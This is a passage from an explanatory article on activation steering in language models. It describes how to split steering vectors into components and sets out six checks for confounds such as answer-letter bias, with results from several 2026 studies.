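5. Keep the directions whose descriptions relate to the medical texts, match the effect on new instructions and do not duplicate one another.

Three-quarters of the way through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the components were clinical treatment, references to research, immunology, and frequent use of the word "patients". The last is closer to a verbal habit than to medical knowledge, so a researcher might well want to remove it.

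To measure how consistent each vector's effect was, the researchers had a language model name the main change in each of 128 steered answers, then computed the average cosine similarity of the names' text embeddings. They also repeated the procedure with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible.

| Model and depth | Whole vector | Autoencoder components | SVD components |
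|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-quarters | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, halfway | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-quarters | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |

The whole vector was the least consistent in every case. In Qwen, its effects ranged from immune signalling to the fuel that cars use in heavy traffic. SVD scored higher than the autoencoder in three of the four cases, so SVD, the simpler method, may be good enough on medical text. The autoencoder has an advantage for finding finer components, because its concepts became more specific with more directions, while SVD gained little from them.

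Dissecting a vector shows which components it contains, but the researcher must decide which of them are confounds. They can then subtract a confound with the formula used for the planted topic. The medical experiments steer with single components and do not test how well the rest of the vector works after a confound is removed.

The method takes thousands of samples and many calls to a language model, which both describes the components and grades them. It relies on those descriptions being right, but the researchers had no human labels to check them against. The components also depend on the training samples, the random starting point and the number of directions, although different starting points gave broadly similar concepts.

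### Checking a vector

A strong steering effect is only weak evidence that a vector is free of confounds. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other directions. They scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer. If they hold more widely, a vector whose confound component is as large as its concept component could steer almost as well as one without the confound.

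Six checks give better evidence, and the first two require no steering:

| Check | Bad result |
|---|---|
| Words nearest the vector | The list shows a topic, style or format instead of the concept |
| Cosine with suspected confounds | A value well outside the range for random directions |
| Shuffled labels | Vectors from shuffled labels steer about as well as the real one |
| Swapped answer letters | The effect follows the old letter instead of the meaning |
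| New templates | The model starts giving the target answer where it is wrong |
| Free text | The answers change in other ways, or the effect disappears |

To find the words nearest to the vector, the researcher applies the logit lens to it, as ojorgensen did to the genre averages. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives the example of a vector for programming with dates in Qwen3-8B. The top words for the difference in means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for the corrected vector were fragments of code for handling dates and times. A vector with a sensible word list may still be confounded, because some confounds, such as length, have no typical words.

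To check a suspected confound, the researcher computes its direction from separate texts that differ only in that feature, such as long and short versions of the same answers. If the steering vector has cosine similarity b with this direction, its cosine similarity with any concept perpendicular to the confound is at most √(1 − b²). This limit is 0.95 for b = 0.3 and 0.87 for b = 0.5, so a vector that moderately overlaps with the confound can still be close to the concept. Even then, the confound can account for most of the vector's effect, as a test with swapped answer letters shows.

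Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's log-likelihood relative to the contrasting answer by 4.63, averaged over four models. With the five other assignments, steering still raised the old letter's relative log-likelihood by 3.00 to 4.13, while the change for the answer with the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

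The effect came mostly from a small set of directions that strongly influence the choice of letter. The vector's component along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length (a cosine similarity of about 0.39) but produced 96.3% of the push towards the old letter. Removing this component did not strengthen the push towards the meaning. Removing a confound can therefore leave a vector that does very little, in which case the researcher needs new samples with balanced letters.

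The result varies with the data and the model. In a second dataset, on social norms, the same kind of vector followed the answer's meaning more than its letter under all five reassignments. Balanced samples need this check too, since Tan and colleagues found that the letter can still matter in them.

The shuffled-label check tests whether the labels matter at all. The researcher swaps the positive and negative texts in a random half of the pairs, recomputes the vector and steers with it. If the shuffled vector works about as well as the real one, the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. If the real vector works better, a confound could still be responsible, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the concept.

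Shuffled vectors can also retain part of the real vector. When Luo and colleagues swapped each of 128 pairs with a probability of one half, 25.3% of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. This happens because one orientation typically outnumbers the other by about 11 pairs, which leaves a small copy of the real vector or its opposite. Scaling the shuffled vector up to a useful strength enlarges that copy. Adding pairs doesn't help, because the copy and the noise shrink at the same rate.

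Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a stronger effect than the real one, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it. Swapping exactly half of the pairs cancels the part they all share, and reporting each shuffled vector's cosine similarity with the real one shows how much remains. In a later test with balanced swaps, English-to-French vectors outperformed the shuffled vectors and two kinds of random direction in both models tested.

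New templates can reveal that a vector only promotes one answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied logic questions that a small Llama model always answered with "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. It therefore never labeled "Alice is married to Alice" as contradicting "Alice is married to Bob". When they steered only on contradictions, the model answered all of them correctly, so steering seemed to have repaired its reasoning.

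They then applied the same vector to rules the model had already mastered, for example that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" in 298 cases where it was wrong. Their test has four steps:

1. Find related types of question that the unsteered model answers with at least 95% accuracy, and whose correct answer is not the one the vector promotes.
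2. Steer on all of these questions.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many errors are the promoted answer.
4. If accuracy stays high, the vector passes. If it falls and most errors are the promoted answer, the vector mainly pushes that answer.

Free text needs a similar test on prompts where the behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 64 factual questions, one where the user states the wrong answer and one where the user states the right one. A vector against sycophancy should favour the true answer in both. In two models, each scored in two ways, the vector always raised the true answer's score when the user was wrong. In three of the four cases, it also lowered the true answer's score when the user was right, so it seems to have made the model disagree with the user.

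The results changed when people rated the models' written answers instead. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had failed both score-based tests, but steering raised its share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. Steering made almost no difference to the answers of Qwen3-14B, which had passed one of the tests. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with published vectors for Llama 2. A refusal vector had a large effect on two-choice questions but did not increase refusal in written answers, while a sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in written answers. The final check should therefore use the kind of output the vector is meant to change, and compare the length, topic and tone of the answers with and without steering.
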